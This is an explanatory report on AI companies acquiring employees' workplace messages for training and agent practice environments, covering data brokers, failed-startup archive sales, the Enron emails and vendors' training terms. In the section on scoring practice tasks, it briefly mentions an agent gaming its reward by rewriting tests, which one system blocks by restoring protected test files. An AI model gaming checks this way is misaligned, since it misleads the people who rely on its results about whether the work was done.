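# AI companies' access to private workplace communications: consent, ownership and employers' rights

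## Workplace messages, the parties who handle them, and why AI developers want them

Workplace communications are the emails, chat messages, meeting recordings and transcripts, and ticket comments that people create on systems an employer provides. AI developers now seek archives of these messages from real businesses, mainly to train agents, which are AI models that carry out office tasks with tools such as a mailbox or a code repository. Employers usually control the archives and can share or sell them. The employees, customers and others who wrote the messages have seldom had a say in that decision.

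In an invented but ordinary example, a small company that sells billing software shares a chat channel with a customer. On Tuesday morning the customer's bookkeeper writes that the totals on three invoices are a cent too high. An engineer replies that she suspects last week's change to the rounding code. Her manager asks for a fix before month-end. The engineer says she can do it, although the colleague who wrote the code is on sick leave with back trouble again. The manager replies with a joke about the colleague's sick leave.

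The two employees see these five messages, and so does the bookkeeper, who works for another firm and never signed the billing company's staff policies. The colleague with the bad back may never see the thread, though it records a fact about his health. Their employer can see more than any of them because it can collect every thread in the workspace. The platform vendor, which supplies the chat or mail software (Slack, which Salesforce owns, or Microsoft or Google), stores the messages on its servers and handles them under a contract with the employer. If the employer sells its archive, it may involve a data broker, a firm that finds, prepares and resells such collections. A broker that cleans the messages itself sees them with the names still in them. The AI developer gets whatever remains after the cleaning and has no relationship with anyone in the thread.

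### What an employer can keep, search and export

On paid plans, Slack keeps messages for the lifetime of the workspace unless the owner chooses a shorter period. Salesforce explains in its training material that by default Slack keeps no log of edits or deletions, so a message its author deletes will not appear in an export file. The owner can change a setting to save every edit and deletion, and a company approved for full exports can remove messages from channels while keeping them available in the export. An employee who notices that an old message is gone therefore cannot tell whether the company still has it.

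What an employer can export from Slack depends on its plan. On every plan, workspace owners and administrators can export public channels. To export private channels and direct messages on the Free and Pro plans, the owner must apply to Slack, which rejects the application unless the owner shows valid legal process, members' consent, or a requirement or right under the law. On the Business+ and Enterprise plans, the owner applies for a self-serve tool that can export all conversations, and is responsible for ensuring that the company has suitable employment agreements and policies and that the law permits each export. Once approved, a Business+ owner can schedule full exports weekly or monthly, according to Slack's *Export your workspace data*. Enterprise owners can also export all of a single member's conversations, or connect outside archiving software that copies files as well as text.

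Slack says a company might need to export data for a harassment inquiry, to meet a financial regulator's archiving rule, to comply with a court order or to answer a former employee's request for their own data. It does not list sale to an AI developer, but an export for that purpose would produce the same file. Both companies in the billing thread could export it, because Enterprise exports for legal and compliance work include channels shared with outside organisations.

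Microsoft Teams stores a copy of each chat in a hidden folder in every participant's mailbox, where compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which are built for finding records in legal cases. They can search one-to-one chats, group chats and chats with guests, and Microsoft also lists meeting recordings and transcripts as searchable. Private channels are searchable too, and in late 2025 Microsoft began giving each one its own mailbox for search instead of keeping copies in its members' mailboxes. If a company has a seven-year retention policy and an employee deletes a message after a month, the message disappears from the app but stays searchable until at least seven years after it was posted. When an employee leaves and the company closes the account, chats under a retention policy stay searchable in an inactive mailbox.

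Only some people in a company hold these powers. Microsoft reserves chat searches for members of an eDiscovery Manager role group, so the manager in the billing thread would have to belong to that group to run one. Some organisations also don't keep every message. Michigan State University's *Teams Chat Retention Policy* describes a setting under which Teams deletes a chat message 14 days after it is sent. IT and legal departments often made such decisions with lawsuits in mind, but the decisions now determine how much of an archive exists for anyone to sell.

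### Monitoring, retrieval, training and practice environments

Public debate about "AI reading our Slack" tends to conflate four activities with different consequences. Monitoring is when an employer searches or reviews its own archive, as in a harassment inquiry. Retrieval is when an assistant reads stored messages to answer a request, without changing the underlying model. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters using data. A reinforcement learning environment, or RL gym, is a simulated workplace in which an agent practises tasks and receives a score.

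| Activity | What the copy consists of | Who holds it | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Search results or an export file | The employer, with the platform vendor as host | Largely: the employer can delete its copies unless a legal duty requires it to keep them |
| Retrieval | The messages relevant to a request, plus any logs or memory | The platform vendor or the assistant's provider | Partly: ending access stops new reading, but logs and memory need their own deletion |
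| Training | A prepared copy of the archive, and its effect on the model | The AI developer | The developer can delete the copy; the effect on the model is hard to remove |
| Reinforcement learning environment | Messages, tickets and files arranged as a mock company | The AI developer, and often the firm that built it | Each holder can delete the environment; what agents learned in it remains |

The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the table. Claude Tag, an assistant that Anthropic launched in June 2026, joins a Slack channel as a shared participant. *Bringing Claude Tag into Slack is about making AI multiplayer* (Hale, 2026) describes it summarising chats and setting reminders, which is plain retrieval. *Anthropic's @Claude Enters Workplace As A Slack Channel Coworker* (Montti, 2026) reports that it also remembers conversations, which creates another store of what people wrote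 but is not training.

Environments and training also overlap, since environments are usually built to train agents. A developer who trains directly on an archive adjusts the model to predict the messages themselves, and the model may memorise some of them. In an environment, the messages form the setting in which the agent acts, and training reinforces the actions that earned a good score. This exposes the text less directly, but messages could still leak, because if an agent quoted a colleague's message in a successful reply, training would reinforce the quotation too.

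### Why demand arose

Early language models learned mostly from the public internet. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, judged that the labs had exhausted that supply by late 2024, according to a Forbes article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Public text was also a poor guide to office work. A web page may contain a finished report, but rarely the request that prompted it, the wrong drafts or the argument over which figures to use. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* cites an earlier report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on reinforcement learning (RL) gyms.

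Some evidence suggests that AI agents do worse on tasks with few public examples. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from requests that employees of an AI startup with more than 100 staff made to an agent through the company's chat platform between March and May 2026. Marketing and finance tasks were harder than most. The researchers found that these tasks combined heavy reading with company-specific conventions that are less common in public data, and they suggest that this may partly explain the lower scores. That explanation is reasonable, but they ran no experiment to isolate the cause.

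### From a ticket to a practice task

The rounding fault shows what an AI developer gets from a company's linked records. The bookkeeper's complaint becomes ticket 4127 in the company's tracking software, with the three invoices attached. The chat thread adds the month-end deadline and the engineer's suspicion about last week's change. On Thursday the manager emails the customer the corrected totals and says the fix is live. The code change, which cites the ticket number, alters two lines of the rounding function and adds a test that recalculates the three invoices. The ticket number, dates and names link the four records. Keeping those links intact, known as referential integrity, lets the developer read the records as the history of one job.

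A builder starts by restoring the company's records to their state on Tuesday morning, which means bringing back the faulty code, reopening the ticket and removing Thursday's email because it gives away the answer. Software can do much of the work on the code. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes real software issues, analyses how each repository installs, builds a working copy and extracts the relevant tests. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a similar method that links issues, the surrounding code and the edits people made. The builder then prepares the instruction. Zhong and colleagues checked whether each employee's request made sense on its own, then rewrote it as a single prompt, which here might read "Resolve ticket 4127 and tell the customer."

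The builder then needs a way to score the result. For the code, the new test must go from failing to passing, and the older tests must still pass so that the repair doesn't break anything else. In *Maco-RL* (2026), the reward for such a task is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise, and the system restores protected test files before checking so that an agent cannot earn the reward by rewriting the tests. For the email and the ticket, the builder needs a checklist. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes checklists of yes-or-no items in which ordinary code checks the definite items, such as a value in a database, and a language model judges the open-ended ones. Further checks test for unintended changes to unrelated files.

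For ticket 4127 a builder might write five items: the ticket is closed, the email went to the right customer, it states the correct totals, it explains the fault clearly, and no other ticket has changed. One simple scoring rule, invented here for illustration, is

score = c × k / 5

where c is the code result (0 or 1) and k is the number of items the agent meets. An agent that repairs the code but misstates a total meets four items and scores 0.8. A flawless email about a repair that does not work scores 0. The agent attempts the task many times, and training shifts its parameters towards the attempts that scored well.

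Most raw material is discarded in this process. Zhong and colleagues recovered 5,291 candidate tasks and kept 852, about 16 per cent, after discarding those that had missing files, depended on outside networks or had other defects. Their records already began with a request to an agent, so they had an easier start than someone building tasks from old email. They kept the data private because the sessions contained internal company material. If such losses are typical, a developer who wants tens of thousands of tasks needs archives from many companies.

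The checklist for ticket 4127 does not use the joke or the remark about sick leave, so a builder could cut both without changing how the score works. But such clutter is part of the commercial appeal of real archives. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells AI labs a mock holding company for agent practice, told Forbes that labs realise "the noise in the real-world environments is required to accurately test models." Ansari has a product to sell, but his point has some merit, because an agent can learn from the sick-leave remark not to wait for an answer from the man who wrote the code.

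Developers can also use records from an invented company. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains small models in synthetic copies of Jira, a widely used ticket system, and computes the reward from the agent's actions alone. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) has a language model write a day of Slack messages for a fictional engineering firm, with instructions to sound like coworkers. Inventing the records avoids most of the privacy problem, but it can take a lot of work. The workspace in *SlackBench* (2026) holds only about 3,000 messages, yet people wrote about 35 per cent of them and substantially rewrote another 35 per cent, partly to remove text that sounded too much like AI and claims that did not match the linked code. By contrast, cielo24, the defunct transcription firm in the Forbes article, already had 13 years of chat between real employees.

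### The Enron emails

Researchers had a real corporate email archive long before this market existed. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) collected its email while investigating the manipulation of energy prices. On 5 March 2003 FERC announced that it intended to publish the material and gave the companies and individuals that had submitted it a week to comment. Enron did not respond, according to FERC's notice in the Federal Register (2003). The emails went online on 26 March. FERC had not sought the consent of each person who wrote a message. Employees found out afterwards, and some phoned the agency's hotline because their personal information was on the internet.

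FERC took the emails down on 7 April, the day a federal appeals court ordered it to. It later restored those nobody had objected to, but held back 141,379, about 8 per cent of the total, for review. FERC's *Order on Rehearing and on Motion on Disclosure of Information* (2003) records the first results: staff marked 12,057 documents for re-release and 5,128 for permanent removal, including some with social security numbers, home telephone numbers, performance evaluations and personal photographs. FERC also acknowledged in the order that staff had mistakenly cleared for re-release some documents that contained personal information.

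Leslie Kaelbling of MIT then bought a copy of the collection, a team at the research institute SRI repaired it, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University distributed it, according to Cohen's site, as quoted in the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015). Cohen's version has no attachments and omits some messages that affected employees asked to have removed. The original posting held 1.5 million emails and Cohen's version 517,431, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set*. *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (Klimt and Yang, 2004) reports 619,446 messages from 158 users in the raw corpus, and 200,399 after removing duplicates and computer-generated folders.

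Ten years after the release, EDRM (2013), a standards body for electronic evidence, and the software firm Nuix announced that they had found and removed more than 10,000 items containing personal data from another widely used version of the emails. Of these, 572 contained social security or other national identity numbers for thousands of people, and 532 contained highly personal information, such as medical or legal problems. As of August 2026, the emails were still available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One edition there, *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST*, has 1,226,178 messages and was changed to reduce the privacy risk. Its page lists benchmarks for AI agents as one possible use.

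## How company message archives are sold for AI training

The archives that AI developers want today are mostly sold under private contracts, unlike Enron's emails, which researchers could get because a regulator put them online. In August 2026 the technology publication The Information interviewed about 20 founders, data brokers and financial advisers. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026) reports that they said demand for internal chats, emails, recorded video meetings and code histories had surged within months, and that the parties kept most deals secret. Public knowledge of the trade therefore comes from the few who chose to talk about selling or refusing to sell, and from brokers, who have an interest in making the trade look large.

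### The firms in the market

Companies that help startups shut down were among the early suppliers. SimpleClosure, which handles the payroll, taxes and investor settlements of failing startups, launched a platform called Asset Hub in April 2026 to sell their data. By then it had arranged nearly 100 such sales in a year. Anna Tong reported the figures in Forbes and named cielo24, the transcription firm with 13 years of staff chat, as one of the sellers. Buyers typically paid between $10,000 and $100,000, and the sales brought in a little over $1 million in total, according to heise's *Lucrative internal data*. If the number of sales and the total are both right, the average price was not much above $10,000, and most sellers were near the bottom of the range.

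By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, and SimpleClosure expected it to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of 2026. These figures come from an MIT Technology Review investigation, summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). It is unclear whether the 150 include the earlier 100. Returning $10 million over 150 deals would average about $67,000 each, so either prices had risen steeply since the spring or SimpleClosure expected a very busy end to the year. Its chief executive, Dori Yona, said that 47 per cent of the company's deals now include a sale of code or data. A rival, Sunset, also has a fast-growing data resale business.

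Protege, a New York data broker, also works with companies that are not closing. Its chief executive, Bobby Samuels, said its transactions had grown from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million in 2026. Eastmoney's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the $30 million as the figure for only the same months of 2025, but the volume at least tripled on either reading. The total is weak evidence of how much Protege trades in workplace communications, because it also sells medical images and footage of Polish football, as The Information reported when the broker was a year old.

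Other buyers prepare the data for AI developers or use it to build practice environments for AI models, known as reinforcement learning (RL) gyms. Surge AI buys archives for its RL gyms. Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, built its business on hiring contractors to give feedback on AI models, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In 2026 it began looking for failed or recently acquired startups whose internal records it could buy. SpaceX's AI unit was considering similar purchases in September, according to a Bloomberg report that Newsroom America cites.

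### A sale from approach to resale

Suppose the billing-software company with the rounding fault runs out of money. If it hires a firm such as SimpleClosure to wind it up, that firm can offer to sell the company's data as part of the service. A broker may also write to the company unprompted. The AI-agent startup Warmly announced in late June 2026 that the software company HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later, Mercor emailed Warmly's founder, Maximus Greenwald, offering up to $300,000 for the startup's internal records. Greenwald received four such offers in total and refused them all.

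Some bidders give a company only 48 hours to accept, according to a Business Insider article cited in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl* (Stenlund, 2026). That is hardly enough time for a lawyer to read the customer contracts, and a seller would struggle to consult its staff.

The seller then lists the systems that hold its records. Mercor's email to Greenwald listed Slack chats, the code history on GitHub, project records in Asana, files on Google Drive and transcripts of staff meetings. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup in 2026 and sold its data through SimpleClosure, had workspace data in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack. Buyers ask for several systems at once because the records of a single job, such as the billing company's repair, are spread across them.

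Next, someone has to check what the company is allowed to sell. SimpleClosure helps its customers work this out, as Gizmodo noted when Asset Hub opened, and Protege offers a similar assessment. The billing company would have to read its employment agreements and its contract with the bookkeeper's employer, which may well promise confidentiality. Stenlund points out that a company's right to use its records does not obviously include a right to sell them for training. Greg Ewing, an attorney, called such data "legally radioactive" in an interview with MIT Technology Review.

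An acquisition can exclude the acquired company's message archive. HubSpot said that its deal with Warmly was for talent and included no data. After such a deal, a broker can present the old messages to a founder as a leftover asset that the acquirer has not paid for.

Once the parties agree on a price, an administrator exports the records with the tools that companies already have for lawsuits and harassment investigations. Slack sets conditions for exporting private conversations on its cheaper plans, so a small startup might have to ask its staff before selling their direct messages, while a company with a more expensive plan and an approved export tool could download them without asking anyone.

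Firms differ on who removes the personal details, and when. SimpleClosure says it removes them before a buyer receives the data. In the arrangement that Financial News and Stenlund describe, an intermediary buys the archive, cleans it and then sells it to an AI developer. For the engineer with the bad back, the difference affects who sees his name beside the joke about his sick leave. Under SimpleClosure's procedure, the wind-down firm that his employer hired sees it. Under the other, an outside trader sees it too, and holds a copy of the uncleaned file until the cleaning is finished.

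Nearly all the data firms say that no personally identifiable information goes into AI models, according to a WIRED passage in *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, from the American privacy group EPIC. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, EPIC's general counsel, doubts that anonymising the messages solves the problem. Some legislators share this doubt. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that a bill in Washington state would ban the sale of even de-identified workplace records.

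The contract may be a licence or a sale. Under a licence, the seller keeps its rights in the archive and lets the buyer use a copy on stated terms. If the licence is not exclusive, the seller can license the same messages again. Asset Hub offers licences, and Mercor was willing to buy or license Warmly's records. The choice probably matters less to the people who wrote the messages than to the seller, because an AI developer may have trained a model on the text before a licence expires, and the effect of that training is hard to remove. A seller that has since dissolved also cannot check whether the buyer deleted its copy.

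Resale can pass messages to companies the original seller never dealt with. Protege gathers data from groups of suppliers, cleans and organises it, and sells access to the combined collection. The billing company's thread could reach several AI developers this way, mixed with threads from other companies. The proceeds tend not to reach the staff. MIT Technology Review found that money from a failed startup's data typically goes to senior creditors and investors.

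None of these accounts includes a step where the company tells its staff. Stenlund reports that employees often do not know their employer can sell their internal messages, and in a shutdown many will have left before anyone exports the archive. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, told MIT Technology Review that employers should get workers' express consent before selling their data, but that no federal law bans such sales. Bankruptcy sales are more open because a court must approve them, which gave the flight attendants' union at Spirit Airlines a chance to object when Google bought the airline's data.

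### Prices offered and prices paid

Brokers also approach companies that are still in business. WIRED reviewed several of their pitches in November 2026. The brokers offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for documents, emails, Slack messages, tickets and, in some cases, call transcripts, and one email mentioned a possible $2 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). A person involved in the pitches predicted that data sales would become a more common source of company revenue than advertising.

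Buyers may also approach individual workers. The reporter Jules Roscoe describes one such offer in *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Handshake, a job-search platform that also recruits people to train AI models, offered $1,000 for each "case", meaning the full record of one news story from the pitch to any published correction. Each case had to contain at least 50 documents in at least three file types. Handshake said it would use the material to test how well AI handles professional work. It made the offer to Roscoe personally, although the documents it wanted included interview transcripts and the editor's markup, in which other people clearly had an interest.

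| Seller or target | Price | Material | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups using SimpleClosure, to April 2026 | Usually $10,000 to $100,000 each | Slack archives, emails, source code | Nearly 100 sales |
| Keelan Miskell's crypto startup, 2026 | About $25,000, plus about $15,000 | Code for the larger sum, workspace data for the smaller | Payment for the workspace data still pending in October |
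| Warmly, July 2026 | Up to $300,000 | Chats, code, project records, files, meeting transcripts | Warmly refused |
| Companies whose pitches WIRED reviewed, November 2026 | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Documents, emails, Slack messages, tickets | Offers only |
| Jules Roscoe, October 2026 | $1,000 a case | At least 50 linked documents on one story | Offer only |
| Spirit Airlines, 2026 | $10 million | 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages, 176,000 employee records | Court approved the sale in November |

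Apart from the Spirit sale, the large sums in the table are offers, and the completed sales are small. A pitch costs the broker nothing, and the final price may fall once the buyer has seen what the archive contains. The companies also differ, since a business that is still trading is likely to have more records than a startup that lasted three years. A founder whose company resembles Miskell's should expect something closer to $40,000 than to $2 million, most of it for the code.

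The brokers' figures for the whole market deserve more suspicion. Their pitches to companies cited more than $45 billion in spending on private data by AI labs. The research firm Gartner expects annual spending on AI training data to reach nearly $6.5 billion in 2027, up from less than $1 billion in 2025, according to Stenlund. The brokers' number is about seven times Gartner's forecast. They may have added up several years or counted other kinds of spending, but they were trying to persuade companies to sell, so a company weighing an offer should not rely on their figure.

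### What makes an archive valuable

Buyers consider an archive's size, but they care more about what the messages show. Nick Heiner, who leads Surge AI's work on RL gyms, told MIT Technology Review that varied, in-depth conversations can make one company's Slack history alone more valuable than another company's chats, email and calendars combined. A channel full of automatic alerts adds millions of messages but very few decisions. Even a short thread about a billing problem is useful if a gym builder can connect it to a repair that worked.

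Stenlund reports that legal and accounting records are in particular demand because buyers see great potential for automation in those fields. SimpleClosure has obtained especially large sums for the archives of health and finance companies. Messages in all these fields are likely to contain patients' details or clients' secrets, so the archives that sell for the most may also be the hardest to clean.

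Exclusivity raises the price because it keeps the same material away from competing developers, but it also prevents the seller from licensing the archive again. To judge whether the higher price is worth it, a founder needs to know what the material is worth to later buyers. Most deals are secret, so the broker is usually the only one in the negotiation who knows.

Buyers will pay far more for records that are already linked to one another, as a rough calculation shows. Google's $10 million for Spirit's data comes to less than two cents per email or Teams message, even if the whole price is assigned to the messages and none to the employee records. Handshake's offer comes to as much as $20 a document, about a thousand times more, but it was for complete, hand-picked histories of single stories. The buyer of a bulk archive has to find the usable jobs in it, and most of the material may prove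 useless, as most of Zhong and colleagues' candidate tasks did.

Nobody outside the AI companies can say whether the archives are worth these prices. MIT Technology Review found that, as of October 2026, no company had released a test comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. A developer could run such a test by training one copy of a model in environments built from real archives and another in invented companies of similar size, then giving both the same office tasks from a business that neither had seen. Developers keep buying archives, which suggests that they have privately found some benefit, though they might also buy simply because their competitors do.

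Futurism's *Whale Fall* questions whether a failed company's records are the best preparation for succeeding in business. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the records. In a practice environment, an agent is scored on whether it completes a task correctly, such as fixing invoices, so the company's later failure makes no difference. A model trained directly on the messages learns to predict what the staff wrote, including any poor decisions that caused the company to fail. The worry is therefore stronger for direct training, and a comparison test could measure it.

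### The Mercor breach

Each sale creates new copies of the archive, and any firm that holds one can leak it. Mercor suffered a serious breach in the spring of 2026, a few months before it wrote to Warmly. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects software to different language models. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had linked the attack to TeamPCP, a group known for planting malware in software that many programmers use. Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the group's campaign had breached it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats.

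Lapsus$, a gang that steals data for extortion, then claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code. It posted samples online. Fortune, citing TechCrunch, reported that they contained what appeared to be Slack data, internal ticketing information and two videos that purportedly showed Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors.

The theft of Slack messages is thus an allegation with some supporting evidence. Mercor confirmed the security incident, but its spokesperson did not immediately answer questions from The Record about the gang's claims. The security news site teiss reported that Mercor had not confirmed a connection between the breach and Lapsus$, and that nobody had independently verified the extent or authenticity of the data. The descriptions of the samples suggest that they came from Mercor's own workplace systems, and are not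 evidence that the gang obtained an archive Mercor had bought from another company.

Soon after the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor and began its own investigation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits within weeks. Mercor remained interested in other companies' messages, and in August, about five months after the attack, it bid for the Spirit archive and its 500 million Teams messages but lost to Google.

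After the breach, Mercor said that it was communicating directly with customers and contractors as appropriate. The people whose messages are in a purchased archive are usually neither customers nor contractors of the company that holds it. If a broker lost the billing company's uncleaned messages, it would have to trace the bookkeeper and the engineer with the bad back through an employer that no longer existed in order to notify them, and neither would have known that the broker had their messages.

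## Access through workplace software and AI assistants

Work messages can also reach an AI model without being sold, through the software people write them in. Slack, Microsoft and Google have built AI features into their chat, mail and meeting products, and employers can connect outside assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to the same messages. Most of this access is retrieval, in which the AI tool looks up messages to answer a request. Whether a vendor may also train on the messages depends mainly on its contract with the employer.

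### The employer as the vendor's customer

When the billing company's engineer joined its Slack workspace, she accepted Slack's *User Terms of Service* (2023). The terms define her employer as the "Customer" and her messages and files as "Customer Data", which she acknowledges the customer owns. She also accepts that her employer can export messages, change how long Slack keeps them, connect other companies' software or share channels, and that doing so may disclose what she wrote. Copyright and employment law may assign ownership of a message differently.

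An employee who uses Slack at work accepts its user terms, but her employer's own contract with Slack prevails if the two conflict. She agrees that the employer alone must tell her about its policies, obtain any consent the law requires and deal with her complaints about the data. Slack's liability to her for breaking the user terms is limited to $100. If she objects to a change to the terms, she can ask her employer to close her account, but this is impractical when her whole team works in Slack.

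Vendors have good reasons for this structure. A company needs consistent rules for its records, and a thread would make little sense if participants could withdraw their own messages. But the structure protects employees only if the employer informs them and asks for any consent it needs, and Slack does not promise to check. Slack's *Privacy Policy* refers employees with questions about a workspace's settings back to the employer, and Slack's *Data Request Policy* (2019) does the same for outsiders who want customer data. If the billing company has closed, there may be nobody left to answer.

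Administrators also control the AI settings. Google's Workspace Intelligence searches a company's Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat for material to help the Gemini assistant answer questions (Google privacy hub, 2026). Administrators can turn off a source for the whole organisation, but all supported sources are on by default (Help Net Security, *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data*, 2026).

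In January 2026 Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default for most business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Word, Teams and other work apps. It left them off in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the EFTA countries, such as Norway. According to Microsoft, only a company's global administrator can change the setting, not individual employees.

### The Slack dispute of May 2024

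In May 2024, Slack's *Privacy Principles* stated that its systems analysed customer data, including messages and files, to develop AI and machine-learning models. Slack included every workspace unless its owner opted out. Many users objected to this default after Corey Quinn, an executive at the DuckBill Group, posted about the principles on X. According to UC Today's *Slack Updates AI Principles After Customer Data Training Uproar*, Quinn asked in disbelief what Slack was doing with users' direct messages and files.

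Employees could not individually opt out of contributing to Slack's global models. An employee who objected had to persuade a workspace owner to email Slack with the workspace's address and the subject line "Slack Global model opt-out request". The request then applied to everyone in the workspace, including employees who were happy to contribute.

Slack replied in a blog post on 17 May, according to Stanford University IT's *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024). In the copy now online, Slack (2025) says it had used conventional machine learning since 2017 to rank search results and recommend channels, colleagues and emoji. The models learned from numbers that Slack derived from activity in the workspace. For example, a count of how often the engineer and her manager interact helps Slack suggest the manager when she starts a new conversation. The time of the last message in a channel helps Slack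 decide whether to suggest archiving the channel. Slack said these models never had direct access to the text of messages, whether in public channels, private channels or direct messages.

Slack AI, which customers then bought separately, used large language models from other companies to write summaries and answer questions. Slack said it did not train those models on customer data or share the data with the companies that made them. A customer that opted out of Slack's conventional machine learning would lose no features, though recommendations might become slightly worse.

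Slack also rewrote its *Privacy Principles*. The new version stated that the company did not develop generative models using customer data, and it limited the sentence about analysing messages to "non-generative" models. CIO Dive reported that Slack told customers it had changed the language but not its practices. Aaron Maurer, a Slack employee, had already conceded that the page needed a more careful explanation, according to ITPro's *Slack refutes claims that customer data is used to train AI models*.

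The new page still said that Slack's systems analysed messages, while the blog post said its models did not access message content. Both statements can be true, because other software can analyse a message without passing its text to the model that Slack trains. For emoji suggestions, a model that Slack did not train on its customers' messages could detect whether a message was cheerful. Slack's own model then used only how often people in that workspace had attached each emoji to messages with that mood.

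Quinn was therefore right about the default and the awkward opt-out. Stanford's IT department rejected the more alarming claim that Slack trained its generative AI product on customers' messages. The evidence against that claim is Slack's own account of its systems, which employees have no practical way to check.

### Slack's terms in 2026

Slack's current contract lets the company do more with customer data than its help pages describe. Under supplemental terms that Slack (2026) updated on 27 February, the customer "instructs" Salesforce to process the customer's data to train models for services and features the customer can use. The instruction also covers research on products that the customer will receive at no additional cost. The customer keeps its data, and Salesforce owns the aggregated machine-learning results. The clause does not exclude generative models. An employer gives this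 instruction by accepting the terms, and employees do not have to agree separately.

In 2024, Slack said in its *Privacy Principles* that it did not train generative models on customer data. In the narrower 2026 wording, Slack says it will not do so unless the customer actively opts in. This protects against a change of default, but it also gives an employer a way to agree to such training on behalf of its whole workforce. The opt-out for predictive models, which make recommendations, still requires an email from an owner.

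Slack has also shortened its promise about shared models. In 2024 it said it did not build them in a way that let them "learn, memorize, or be able to reproduce" customer data. The 2026 page mentions only reproduction. A model can learn from a message without being able to repeat it, so the newer promise covers less, although it may describe machine learning more accurately.

A separate Slack guide lists the company's AI features one by one and states that no customer data trains its global predictive models. Slack still offers an opt-out from such training, possibly because it classes the numbers it derives from messages as usage information, which the guide treats separately from customer data. Whatever the reason, an employer that objects to any such training should send the opt-out email, because the contract still contains the broader instruction.

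### Training terms at other vendors

Microsoft and Google also promise not to train generative models on business customers' messages by default. Their rules on stored prompts and human review differ from Slack's.

| Product | Training of generative models | Who controls it | Retention | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Only if the customer opts in; predictive models learn from customer data by default | The customer opts in; a workspace owner can opt out of predictive training by email | The language model keeps no customer data after a request | Slack employees cannot see message content while developing models |
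| Microsoft 365 Copilot | None on prompts, answers or the company data Copilot reads | Administrators decide which outside models staff can use | Administrators set the period for prompts and answers; users can delete their history | As of 2024, Microsoft had opted Copilot out of human review for abuse |
| Google Workspace with Gemini | Only with the customer's permission | The customer gives permission; administrators turn Gemini on or off | 90 days to indefinitely in Workspace apps; up to 36 months in the Gemini app, with a default of 18 | Only with the customer's permission |

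In August 2023, Zoom customers noticed terms that seemed to let the company train AI on their calls, and Zoom rewrote the terms to rule out training on customers' audio, video and chat. OpenAI's 2025 agreement for business customers barred it from using their content to develop its services unless they explicitly agreed. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms barred it from training models on customer content.

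If the manager pastes the invoice thread into a personal chatbot account, the employer's business terms do not cover that copy. Some consumer services train on chats only with permission, while others do so unless the user opts out, as Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* explains. In August 2026, OpenAI announced Computer History, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. If someone turns it on while working, that record could include the employer's systems.

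The business promises also have exceptions. Microsoft offers some new Anthropic models as previews, and Anthropic retains customer data from these under its own terms. According to Microsoft, these models stay off until an administrator enables them, even where other Anthropic models are on by default. An employee might not notice any difference between the two kinds of model, even though a preview would send their words to a company with a different agreement.

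An employee who rates an answer from Gemini in a Google Workspace app can send Google the prompt and the answer along with the rating. Unless the employee clears the relevant boxes, the submission can also include the emails or documents Gemini used, some of which colleagues could have written. Google may keep this feedback for up to 18 months and use it to fix bugs and improve its products, but says it does not train the models behind Workspace on it.

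Asking an assistant for help also creates a new record. Microsoft logs work prompts and responses in Copilot Chat, and a company's IT administrator can view them with search and audit tools. If the manager asked Copilot how to handle the colleague's sick leave, the employer could later find the question as well as the original joke.

All these promises restrict the vendor but leave the employer free to export its messages and sell them elsewhere. Microsoft's promise, for example, did not apply to Spirit Airlines' decision to sell its Teams messages to Google.

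### How connectors read messages

A connector links an AI assistant to a company's other software. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* explains how outside apps can search Slack messages through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another.

Suppose the engineer asks a connected assistant what the customer said about the invoice totals. The assistant searches Slack on her behalf, but only the conversations she can open. Slack returns the matching messages with their senders' names and, on request, the messages just before and after them. The assistant can then request the full thread. Its language model processes this text along with her question and writes an answer. By then the assistant has the bookkeeper's complaint, because the search includes channels shared with outside companies, and probably also the remark about the colleague's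 back, which is in the same thread.

An administrator must approve the app before anyone can use it. The engineer must also agree before it can search private channels or direct messages, and she can withdraw her consent later. This gives her more choice than she has over Slack's own training. But if she lets the assistant search her direct messages, it can also read what other people, such as her manager, wrote to her, and Slack does not ask for their consent.

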